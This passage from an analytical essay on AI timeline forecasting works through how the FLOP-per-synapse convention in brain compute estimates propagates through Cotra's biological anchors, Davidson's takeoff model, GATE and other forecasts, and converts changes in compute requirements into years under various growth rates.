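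Cotra gave similar reasons for a lower estimate. Populations were as large as their habitats allowed, which is probably much larger than an efficient search needs, and survival is a noisy test of ability. But she left the median at 1e41, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, such as that needed to simulate the DNA of very simple ancestors. The distribution has a standard deviation of about five OOMs and a long tail towards lower requirements.

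Existing systems suggest that machine learning needs far less computation than evolution used. If evolution ran at 1e25 FLOP/s, training AlphaStar took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, and training GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, took as much as about two seconds. Using millisecond steps for the worms reduces AlphaStar's figure to 13 microseconds. A convention that counts more operations therefore makes the anchor a less believable guide to how much computation machine learning needs, though it can still serve as a loose upper limit.

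| Uncertainty | Change from 1e41 FLOP, in OOMs |
|---|---|
| Human brain estimate | 0 |
| Duration of 600 million to 1 billion years | +0.3 to +0.5 |
| Population of 1e20 to 1e22 | −1 to +1 |
| Worm synapses updated every millisecond | +2.9 |
| Luck in the evolutionary record | 0 to +6 |
| Environment, up to one copy of Minecraft per worm | 0 to +7.7 |
| Engineers more efficient than evolution | −5, −10 or −25 |

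The choice of brain operation unit affects the evolution anchor's estimate more than the population or the duration of evolution, the two inputs biologists can measure. It has less effect than the possible reduction in compute from a better search.

Raising the anchor should also change the weights a little. Cotra gave a 10% weight to requirements larger than any anchor predicts. With a median of 7.5e43 FLOP, the evolution anchor covers some of those requirements, so a forecaster who adopts time steps for worms should move some of that 10% to the evolution anchor.

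## Neural network anchors and later models that use a brain estimate

Cotra gives the three neural network anchors 65% of the total weight, and they respond more strongly to the brain estimate than the lifetime and evolution anchors do. A tenfold increase in the estimate makes the lifetime anchor ten times larger and a neural network anchor about sixty times larger, because a bigger model needs both more computation per second of experience and more experience.

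### Why the brain estimate counts almost twice

Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

As before, F is FLOP per subjective second (1e16 in the central case), H is the horizon length and P is the number of parameters (3e14). The scaling constants K and α, which Cotra set at about 1,700 and 0.8, convert P into a number of data points, each H subjective seconds long.

Processing one data point takes F × H FLOP, and the number of data points needed for training is K × P^α. With 3e14 parameters, training takes 6.5e14 data points, or about two per parameter.

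Cotra derived P from F. Existing networks mostly used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run of the network on one input). She guessed that a transformative model would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second, because synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and human reaction times are 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, somewhat above the middle on a log scale, because she expected researchers to try to keep the parameter count low to save data.

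With P equal to F/30, the formula becomes

training FLOP = H × K × F^(1+α) / 30^α

so the elasticity is 1 + α, or 1.8. If the brain estimate rises from 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, F rises to 1e17, P rises to 3e15, and the requirement rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63.

The value of α is uncertain. In DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, published two years after Cotra's report, data grows in proportion to parameters, so α is one and the elasticity is two.

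| Anchor | Median horizon | Formula with central values, FLOP | Cotra's median, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | about 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

Cotra's medians are lower than the formula gives because she combined probability distributions instead of single values. The horizon only multiplies the total, so changing the brain estimate moves all three anchors by the same number of orders of magnitude.

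The short-horizon anchor is a partial exception because her correction for training runs that were already affordable removed about 10% of its probability. A bell curve centred on 1e31 with a standard deviation of 4.5 OOMs loses about the same share. After the correction, the median of that curve falls by 1.3 OOMs when the brain estimate falls tenfold, and rises by 1.5 OOMs when it rises tenfold. The correction removed less than 5% from the medium and long horizons, so 1.8 OOMs is close to right for them.

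### When a higher count leaves the parameters alone

Merely redefining the FLOP leaves P unchanged, so the elasticity is one. The same thing can happen with a real claim about the brain.

If a forecaster uses Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP per synaptic event instead of one, the brain estimate rises from 1e15 to 4e16 FLOP/s, and F rises to 4e17. With Cotra's ratio of 30, the model then has about 1.3e16 parameters, more than ten times the highest estimate of the brain's synapse count. The training requirement rises about 770-fold.

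But Sarpeshkar claimed that each synapse does more computation, which is no reason to think there are more synapses. If a parameter roughly corresponds to a synapse, the model should still have 3e14 parameters, each involved in more computation. The requirement then rises only 40-fold. For the medium horizon, it is about 2e37 FLOP on the first reading and 1e36 FLOP on this one.

Cotra's anchor describes a scaled-up version of the networks that existed in 2020, which is a reason to keep the ratio of computation to parameters. Holding P at 3e14 would mean about 1,300 FLOP per parameter per second, just above the top of her range. But designers have some control over the ratio. Google's language model GShard used only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass. The chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters.

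The better choice probably depends on why the brain estimate went up. A higher synapse count justifies 1.8, since it suggests a model with more parameters. A higher firing rate or more FLOP per event arguably justifies only 1. Most disagreements about the unit concern firing rate or FLOP per event, so 1.8 may overstate their effect, although Cotra's model gives 1.8 unless someone changes the ratio.

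### The genome anchor

The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains rather than all possible large brains, and Cotra thought researchers might be able to do something similar. F stays at 1e16, H ranges from one year to 32 years, and the median requirement is 3e33 FLOP. Since P no longer depends on F, the elasticity with respect to F is one.

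Taken literally, the anchor describes a network that performs more than ten million FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra doubted that anyone in 2020 could design one, partly because researchers would already have been building such networks if it were easy. She thought it more plausible that developers would train an ordinary large network, and that the genome is only a guide to how much of the data needs a long horizon. The elasticity is still one on that reading if long-horizon data account for most of the computation.

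The brain estimate also affects how believable the genome anchor is. Cotra tested the anchor by asking what it would cost to train a model that picks up a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed the model would need about a tenth of a mouse brain's computation, or 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and data points one hour long. With ordinary scaling, training would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, so it wasn't surprising that nobody had done it. If the parameter count is instead set by the size of the mouse genome, which is about as large as the human one, the cost falls below $3 million. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn this quickly but had little success, and Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

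That evidence depends on the unit. Cotra's figure for a mouse brain assumes 1e12 synapses at about one FLOP per second each. At 100 FLOP per event, the genome-based cost rises to about $270 million, and the lack of success is no longer surprising. A forecaster who prefers a high count should therefore give the genome anchor somewhat more weight than her 10%. Cotra also placed the AI models of 2020 slightly above bees, but at 100 FLOP per event they would fall well below them.

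### An average over the six anchors

| Anchor | Weight | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1 |
| Neural network, all three horizons | 65% | 1.8 |
| Genome | 10% | 1 |
| Evolution | 10% | 1 if the new unit also applies to worms, otherwise 0 |

The remaining 10% belongs to requirements above every anchor, where the brain estimate has no role. Averaging over the other 90% gives

(0.05 × 1 + 0.65 × 1.8 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 1) / 0.90 ≈ 1.6

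Cotra didn't publish this number. It is simple arithmetic on her weights, and it moves a little with the assumptions:

- Applying the new unit to human brains but not to worms lowers it to 1.5.
- Allowing for the correction for affordable training runs, which weakens the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, also lowers it to about 1.5.
- Setting α to one raises it to 1.7.
- Holding P fixed in the neural network anchors lowers it to exactly one.

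This kind of average is only a rough guide to the median forecast, which depends mostly on the anchors near the middle of the combined distribution. The lifetime and evolution anchors lie far from the middle, and the average without them is 1.7.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift Cotra's forecast by decades. That claim seems too strong if a modest change means a factor of ten. At 1.6 OOMs and the growth rate her assumptions implied, a factor of ten moves the date by about three years. A shift of decades would require a change of many OOMs, or much slower growth in effective compute.

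### Davidson's model

Several later forecasts take Cotra's training requirement as an input, so the brain estimate affects them indirectly. The most influential is the model that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy presented in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates, whereas Davidson made both rates depend on research spending and let AI do part of the research before it can do all of it.

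Davidson's target is AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He put the median training requirement at 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, needs about 10,000 times less compute to train.

On the model's website, the *Monte Carlo analysis* uses a median requirement of 1e36 FLOP and gives a median date of 2043 for full automation of the economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this analysis summarises 10,000 random draws of the model's parameters, and that the site also has a version with a more aggressive requirement. That version has a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP and gives a date of about 2034. Lowering the requirement by five OOMs therefore brings the date forward by a little under ten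 years in this model. With an elasticity of 1.6, the brain estimate would have to fall by about three OOMs to lower the requirement that much.

The requirement affects the speed of the transition as well as its date. These are Davidson's probabilities for the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Requirement of 1e31 FLOP |
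|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If full automation is easy to reach, a long gap between partial and full automation is less likely. Davidson found it hard to get a transition of more than ten years unless full automation required at least 1e38 FLOP, which is Cotra's long-horizon median. So someone who counts more FLOP per synaptic event should expect a later and slower transition.

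Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* also uses the brain estimate directly, to calculate a running cost. A chip that performed about 1e14 FLOP/s rented for $1 an hour, so running a brain's 1e15 FLOP/s would cost about $10 an hour. Davidson used this to justify ignoring cost when asking which tasks AI can perform, since a human professional usually costs more. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the same calculation gives $1,000 an hour, which is too much to ignore at those chip prices. Chips keep getting cheaper, but they would need to become about a hundred times cheaper before the justification could work.

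Davidson's framework also suggests a way to estimate the compute needed for full automation without using a brain estimate. If AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 1e28 FLOP of effective compute, and full automation took 10,000 times as much, the full requirement would be about 1e32 FLOP. This estimate doesn't depend on assumptions about how much compute a synapse performs, but it does depend on the size of the gap between 20% and full automation, which is also very uncertain. Davidson thought AI might do some tasks far more easily than others, in which case the last tasks could take much more than 10,000 times as much compute.

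### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that simulates investment in AI, the automation of work and the resulting growth. It uses the brain estimate most directly to set how much compute AI needs to run, so a higher estimate means that a given stock of chips can replace fewer workers.

GATE ranks all work tasks from easiest to hardest on a scale, i, from zero to one. The minimum computation needed to replace one worker for a year at task i is

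10^(15 + 9i) FLOP

The lower end, 1e15 FLOP a year, is roughly what an early program needed to recognise printed characters. The upper end starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 3e22 FLOP a year. GATE raises this to 1e24 on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. It allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way, a range as wide as Carlsmith's.

Raising the brain estimate tenfold changes the 9 in the formula to 10. The hardest tasks then need ten times as much compute to run, tasks halfway along the scale need about three times as much, and the easiest need the same amount. The elasticity of runtime compute with respect to the brain estimate is therefore i, the task's position on the scale.

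GATE starts in 2025 with about 1e28 FLOP a year available for running AI. At 1e24 FLOP per worker, that would replace 10,000 people at the hardest tasks, out of a world labour force of 3.6 billion. At the ends of the range, it would replace a million people or 100. No AI could do those tasks in 2025, so the range matters mainly later in the simulation, when computing capacity is much larger.

The training requirement is a separate input, which GATE takes from Cotra, with a central value of 10^36.5 FLOP and a range of 10^33 to 10^41. A user who raises the brain estimate tenfold therefore needs to change two settings, adding one OOM to the compute needed to run the hardest tasks and about 1.6 OOMs to the training requirement. Changing only the first would leave the training requirement based on the old brain estimate.

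A higher requirement delays the end of automation more than the beginning. By default, the computation needed to automate 20% of tasks is 45% of the way, in OOMs, from the largest training run at the start of the simulation to the full requirement, so raising the full requirement by 1.6 OOMs raises the 20% point by only about 0.7. In this model, a disagreement about synapses therefore affects forecasts of when AI can do everything more than forecasts of when it starts to affect the economy.

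The brain estimate has a smaller role in GATE's limit on algorithmic progress. One argument for this limit is that a human's first 30 years take 1e24 FLOP, while Davidson's training requirement is 1e36, which suggests that better algorithms could in principle save 12 OOMs. A tenfold higher brain estimate raises the lifetime figure by one OOM and the requirement by about 1.6, so the possible saving grows by 0.6 OOMs. This change is small compared with GATE's range for the limit, which runs from a factor of 50 to 1e8.

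GATE's developers say one could do a sensitivity analysis, and their online version lets users change the inputs and compare the results. They also warn that varying the inputs can't fix problems with the model's structure, such as treating all algorithmic progress as a single multiplier on computation.

### Forecasts with no brain figure

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces the brain with measurements of language models. It uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's error, or loss, on text:

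loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the part of the loss caused by the unpredictability of the text itself, so no model can remove it. The loss above E indicates how much the model's writing differs from human writing per token. As this difference shrinks, a judge needs a longer sample to tell the two apart.

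Epoch AI then asks how much training it would take for a model to write scientific papers that a judge couldn't reliably distinguish from an expert's. AI that could do this would probably be able to do the science too, or so the argument goes. Two judgements replace the brain estimate:

- The length of text over which the model has to pass for an expert. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and a typical paper has about 5,600.
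- How much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. The median is 53 times as much, and the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10 to 290.

Both numbers came from polls of Epoch AI's staff, and the forecast is very sensitive to them. If a developer divides computation optimally between parameters and data, the loss above E is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.15 power of computation. A model therefore needs about 6.5 OOMs more training computation to pass over a text ten times as long. Epoch AI treats the method's results as upper bounds and shrinks them towards 1e25 FLOP, which reduces this increase to about 4.6 OOMs.

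This elasticity is more than twice the 1.8 for the brain estimate in the neural network anchors. The 80% range for the length of text covers about two orders of magnitude (OOMs) and shifts the requirement by more than nine OOMs. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four OOMs and shifts a neural network anchor by about seven, so removing the brain estimate from the forecast doesn't make it more precise.

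The Direct Approach gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as the output of an extrapolation, not as its overall view. The forecast still measures computation in FLOP, but it estimates both the compute required and the compute available from machines, so it doesn't depend on how many FLOP are assigned to a synaptic event. Number format still matters, as it does in any forecast based on chip prices.

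Many current forecasts start from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR measures this by how long the same tasks take human professionals, and records the length at which AI succeeds half the time. According to Sarma and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and may have been growing faster towards the end. To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a task length that would be long enough:

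years = log₂(target length / current length) × doubling time in years

Going from tasks that take one working week (40 hours) to tasks that take one working year (2,000 hours) requires 5.6 doublings, or 3.3 years at seven months per doubling. Two forecasters whose target task lengths differ by a factor of ten get dates just under two years apart, or less if the doubling time has shortened.

Forecasters have to choose the target task length by judgement, much as they do the number of FLOP per synaptic event. Someone who can do any year-long software project might still not be able to run a laboratory, and an employer would usually want a success rate well above half. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau by extrapolating, and that scores can rise for the wrong reasons, for example because test questions have leaked into the training data. The advantage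 of this method is that forecasters can check the trend against each new AI system, whereas better AI systems provide very little evidence about the number of FLOP per synaptic event.

METR's model of the automation of AI research, which has a median of about 2032, comes with a sensitivity analysis that shows how the median date changes with each parameter while the others vary over their plausible ranges. The date moves later if software improvements get harder to find at a faster rate, or if a given amount of progress automates less of the research. Both parameters describe how AI research works, so forecasters can learn about them by watching AI companies, but a new estimate of the FLOP in a synaptic event would not change either one.

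## How many years a factor of ten is worth

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, any given factor in the training requirement is worth a fixed number of years. Let S₀ be the effective compute a developer can afford today, R the training requirement, and g the yearly growth of effective compute in OOMs. After t years the developer can afford S₀ × 10^(gt), which reaches R when

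t = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ S₀) / g

Multiplying the brain estimate by k multiplies R by k^e, where e is the elasticity. That adds e × log₁₀ k to the numerator, so the date moves by

shift in years = e × log₁₀ k / g

Because R and S₀ drop out, a forecaster can calculate how many years a change of unit convention shifts the forecast without knowing how much computation training needs, as long as growth is steady. In most forecasts growth isn't steady, so the shift depends on how fast effective compute is growing around the forecast date.

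### Growth in Cotra's forecast

Three trends add up to g, and a quantity that doubles every T years contributes 0.301/T, since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301. From 2025 onwards, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years for most anchors. With 2.5 years for algorithms,

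g = 0.301/2 + 0.301/2.5 + 0.301/2.5 ≈ 0.39 OOMs a year

This is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, so a factor of ten is worth about 2.6 years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the spending figure in Cotra's spreadsheet as 2.5 years, which makes a factor of ten worth 2.8 years.

Those rates apply only to the middle of the forecast. Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before 2025, doubling about every six months to reach $1 billion for a single training run. She also limited all three trends. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, a figure based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Once spending reached that cap, it would grow with the economy at about 3% a year. Algorithms could improve by at most two to five OOMs, depending on the anchor, and the price of computation could fall by at most about a millionfold.

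| Phase of Cotra's forecast | Growth, OOMs a year | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025, spending doubles every six months | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| After 2025, spending doubles every two years | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Spending at its cap | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| Spending and algorithms at their caps | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| All three at their caps | 0.013 | 78 |

The same convention therefore shifts a distant forecast by more years than a near one. For someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s, a factor of ten in the compute requirement shifts the date by two or three years. For someone who expects it after the easy growth in compute has ended, the shift is four to eight years. In the last phase, when only economic growth still increases compute, adding a factor of ten moves the date into the next century.

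Cotra's 2052 median falls in the slower phases. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years catches up with the cap of one per cent of US GDP (about $200 billion in 2020) in about 2042. The medium-horizon anchor allows three OOMs of algorithmic progress, which would run out by 2040 at a constant rate. (Her curves flatten gradually, so neither limit arrives on a particular date.) Around her median, a factor of ten in the requirement is therefore worth between 3.9 and 7.5 years. With an average elasticity of 1.6, a factor of ten in the brain estimate is worth roughly 6 to 12 years there, compared with about four in the 2030s. A hundredfold change in the brain estimate could shift the forecast by decades, which makes the RAND review's remark about shifts of that size more reasonable than it looks at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year.

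When growth slows, a higher brain estimate also delays the forecast by more than an equally lower one brings it forward. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.39 OOMs a year until 2042 and 0.25 after that, and a forecast date falls in 2041. Under a neural network anchor, a tenfold lower brain estimate cuts the compute requirement by 1.8 OOMs and brings the date forward by 4.6 years. A tenfold higher estimate adds 1.8 OOMs and delays the date by 6.6 years, because the faster growth lasts only one more year.

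### Slower growth rates in the same model

Changing the growth rates can move the forecast by decades even when the training requirements stay the same. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, about computing prices, spending on AI and algorithmic progress. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model without changing its training requirements, and the model's median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

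The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and compute prices would halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years. Together these rates give 0.30 OOMs a year, or 3.4 years per factor of ten. Once algorithmic progress reaches its cap, growth falls to 0.11 OOMs a year and a factor of ten takes nine years.

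They also started from a lower base. They forecast that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, against Cotra's $1 billion for 2025, and they expected a dollar to buy about a fifth as much computation. Together, these differences amount to 2.2 OOMs, or about seven years at their own early growth rate, so most of the 40-year delay comes from slower growth. Hadshar identified the spending trend as the largest single cause.

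By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run had already exceeded the superforecasters' forecast. Hadshar cautions that the forecasters probably didn't accept Cotra's framework. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's model gave about 35% using their inputs.

Matthew Barnett had objected to the growth rates earlier, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. He thought computing prices would halve every three to four years, as they had in the previous decade. With a halving time of 3.5 years, a factor of ten is worth 2.8 years instead of 2.6 while spending is still growing quickly and algorithms are still improving quickly. Once both have reached their caps, it is worth ten years instead of 7.5. The unit convention therefore matters more if chips improve slowly, but mainly in long forecasts.

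### Assumed and observed growth

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective took its figures for assumed growth (3.6-fold) and observed growth (10.7-fold) from this comparison. The observed figure is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

The assumed figure of 3.6 is hard to reproduce. Cotra's rates multiply to about sevenfold growth a year before 2025 and about 2.5-fold after. Averaging over 2020 to 2035 gives roughly 3.5, so the 3.6 could be a blend of the two. It could also be a mistake, since the observed growth of physical computation is also given as 3.6. Crox's own account compares growth of 2.5-fold a year in the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model with about 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. A factor of ten takes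 2.5 years at the first rate and 0.9 years at the second. The observed rates agree well, but the older assumption is uncertain.

Crox also ran Davidson's model with the new numbers, which tests the years formula. He changed the growth rates. He also cut the training requirement by 3.7 OOMs, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, because he judged that AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

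| Growth rates | Full automation, requirement of 1e36 | Full automation, requirement of 2e32 | Difference in the model | Difference by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 2.5-fold | 2040 | 2032 | 8 years | 9.3 years |
| Updated, about 12-fold | late 2034 | late 2028 | 6 years | 3.4 years |

The formula works well with the original rates but badly with the updated ones, probably because 12-fold growth doesn't last in Davidson's model. The model caps a single training run at 10% of the world's AI chips, and faster growth reaches that cap sooner, so the last few OOMs take longer than the first. Converting a large factor into years at the current growth rate will therefore probably give too few years.

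### Is growth holding?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) gives the newest measurements. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying these last two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in computation, consistent with the measured fivefold. Multiplying the fivefold growth by Epoch AI's earlier estimate of threefold annual algorithmic progress gives about 15-fold annual growth in effective compute.

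| Trend | Cotra's rate after 2025 | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold (0.15 OOMs) | 3.5-fold (0.54 OOMs) |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold (0.12 OOMs) | 1.5-fold (0.17 OOMs) |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold (0.12 OOMs) | 3-fold (0.48 OOMs) |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold (0.39 OOMs) | about 15-fold (1.2 OOMs) |

At 15-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about ten months. The difference from Cotra's rate comes about equally from spending and algorithms. She assumed that spending would grow fourfold a year for the first five years, which was close, and then slow sharply in 2025.

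The leading companies' budgets show no such slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If the price trend for chips applies to what these companies rent, Anthropic's computation is growing about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. But rental prices went against that trend in early 2026, when the price of an hour on a chip rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

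A company's total computation is also not the same as its largest training run, and developers now rarely publish figures for individual runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26. That fourfold range equals nearly a year of growth in training computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the case that growth in the initial training stage had paused because companies were short of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance, and that it would resume.

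The industry as a whole is growing more slowly than its leaders. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while because they started with a small share of it, together probably 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% share and increase it by a third each year have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

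Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. To sustain fourfold growth in computation, that investment would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

Cotra's cap is about $330 billion on the same figures. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on all its computation in 2026. A single run that used the whole $50 billion would still be 0.8 OOMs below the cap, and 3.5-fold annual growth would close that gap in a year and a half. Real runs use only part of a company's computation, so reaching the cap would take longer, though probably not decades longer.

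The length of training runs may reach a limit first. It has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate runs will last about nine months by around 2027. Epoch AI argues that longer runs are inefficient. If companies didn't compensate with more chips, growth in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 10.7-fold a year, which again happens to match Crox's figure.

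As far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, effective compute was still growing at its recent rate in late 2026, but extrapolating that rate far into the 2030s would be a mistake. If spending stopped rising while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. A tenfold difference in the compute required would then shift a forecast by about a year and a half.

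### Conventions in years

The next table applies the formula to four sizes of convention, using the growth rates above. Neither Cotra nor Epoch AI published these numbers. Each cell gives the shift in years, first with an elasticity of one, as for the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and then with an elasticity of 1.8, as for the neural network anchors.

| Growth of effective compute | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
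|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold a year (recent trend) | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.5 | 1.7 / 3.1 | 2.6 / 4.6 |
| 10.7-fold (Crox, observed) | 0.3 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 5.2 |
| 4.5-fold (flat spending) | 0.5 / 0.8 | 1.5 / 2.8 | 3.1 / 5.5 | 4.6 / 8.3 |
| 3.6-fold (Crox, assumed) | 0.5 / 1.0 | 1.8 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 6.5 | 5.4 / 9.7 |
| 2.5-fold (Cotra after 2025) | 0.8 / 1.4 | 2.6 / 4.6 | 5.1 / 9.2 | 7.7 / 13.8 |
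| 1.8-fold (spending at its cap) | 1.2 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 7.1 | 7.9 / 14.2 | 11.8 / 21.3 |
| 1.4-fold (algorithms at their cap too) | 2.3 / 4.1 | 7.5 / 13.5 | 15.0 / 27.0 | 22.5 / 40.6 |

The multiply-accumulate convention changes an operation count by a factor of two, which shifts a forecast by three to six months at recent growth rates. A single training run may take nine months, so getting the convention wrong hardly matters. At the same growth rates, Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per synaptic event shifts the forecast by two to three and a half years. Counting an update to every synapse each millisecond gives 1,000 times as many updates as there are synaptic events, which shifts the forecast by about three to five years.

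The second number in each cell applies if a higher brain estimate also means a model with more parameters. If the estimate is higher because of more FLOP per event, not more synapses, the first number is arguably the one to use.

The formula can be used to make a rough forecast. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for the five years since 2020, the same run would have taken 243 times as much compute with 2020 algorithms, or about 1.2e29 FLOP. Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3e34 is 5.4 OOMs higher. At 15-fold annual growth, a developer would reach it in 4.6 years, in early 2030. At Cotra's rate of 2.5-fold, it would take nearly 14 years, until 2039. A tenfold higher brain estimate adds 1.5 years to the first date and 4.6 years to the second. These figures assume constant growth, which is a better assumption for the next two years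 than for the next ten.

### When training runs passed the lifetime levels

In 32 years, a brain performs 1e22 FLOP at the low end of Carlsmith's range (1e13 FLOP/s), 1e24 FLOP at the middle (1e15 FLOP/s) and 1e26 FLOP at the high end (1e17 FLOP/s). The largest training runs have exceeded all three totals.

- **1e22 FLOP:** passed in 2017. The date is the least certain of the three. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, published that October, probably used more than 1e23 FLOP, while the largest runs of 2016 seem to have stayed below 1e22.
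- **1e24 FLOP:** passed by April 2022, when Google published its language model PaLM. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, and at six FLOP per parameter per token that comes to 2.5e24. A Microsoft and NVIDIA model from October 2021 came close, at about 8.6e23 by the same formula.
- **1e26 FLOP:** passed in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the first model above this level according to Epoch AI.

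The first two orders of magnitude took about four and a half to five years, and the next two took just under three. Fivefold annual growth predicts 2.9 years for two orders of magnitude, so the second interval fits the trend almost exactly. The first is longer partly because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than was typical at the time, and language models didn't overtake it until 2020.

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, a factor of 10,000, therefore corresponded to seven to eight years of actual growth in training runs. Before 2017, two people who accepted the unadjusted lifetime anchor but took opposite ends of this range would have forecast dates seven to eight years apart. Both would have been wrong, because none of these runs produced transformative AI. One lifetime's worth of computation wasn't enough with the methods of the time, whichever brain estimate is correct.

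These dates are for physical computation. A requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms is met sooner, because later runs used better algorithms. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP in early 2023, benefited from nearly three years of algorithmic progress, a factor of about 20 at Epoch AI's rate. Its training run was therefore equivalent to about 4e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so effective compute had passed 1e26 about two years before Grok-3.

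With Cotra's penalty of three orders of magnitude, before her correction for affordable runs, the levels become 1e25, 1e27 and 1e29 FLOP. GPT-4 passed the first level in physical computation. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would pass 1e27 around the end of 2025 and 1e29 in late 2028. The largest runs would therefore take less than six years to go from the level based on the lowest brain estimate to the level based on the highest.

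### What the formula leaves out

The formula converts a change in one compute requirement into a shift in one date. Cotra's forecast combines six anchors with different elasticities, and the 10% of the probability above every anchor doesn't move. The combined distribution therefore changes shape as well as position, and its median shifts by a different number of years than its early or late tail does.

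The probability by a given year changes more evenly than the dates do. Between 2030 and 2050, the probability in Cotra's forecast rises by about two percentage points a year, so a four-year delay lowers it by about eight points in a typical year. Between 2050 and 2100 it rises by only 0.6 points a year, so even a 12-year delay lowers it by only about seven. The long delays in the bottom rows of the table matter less than they appear to, because the forecast assigns little probability to each of those years.

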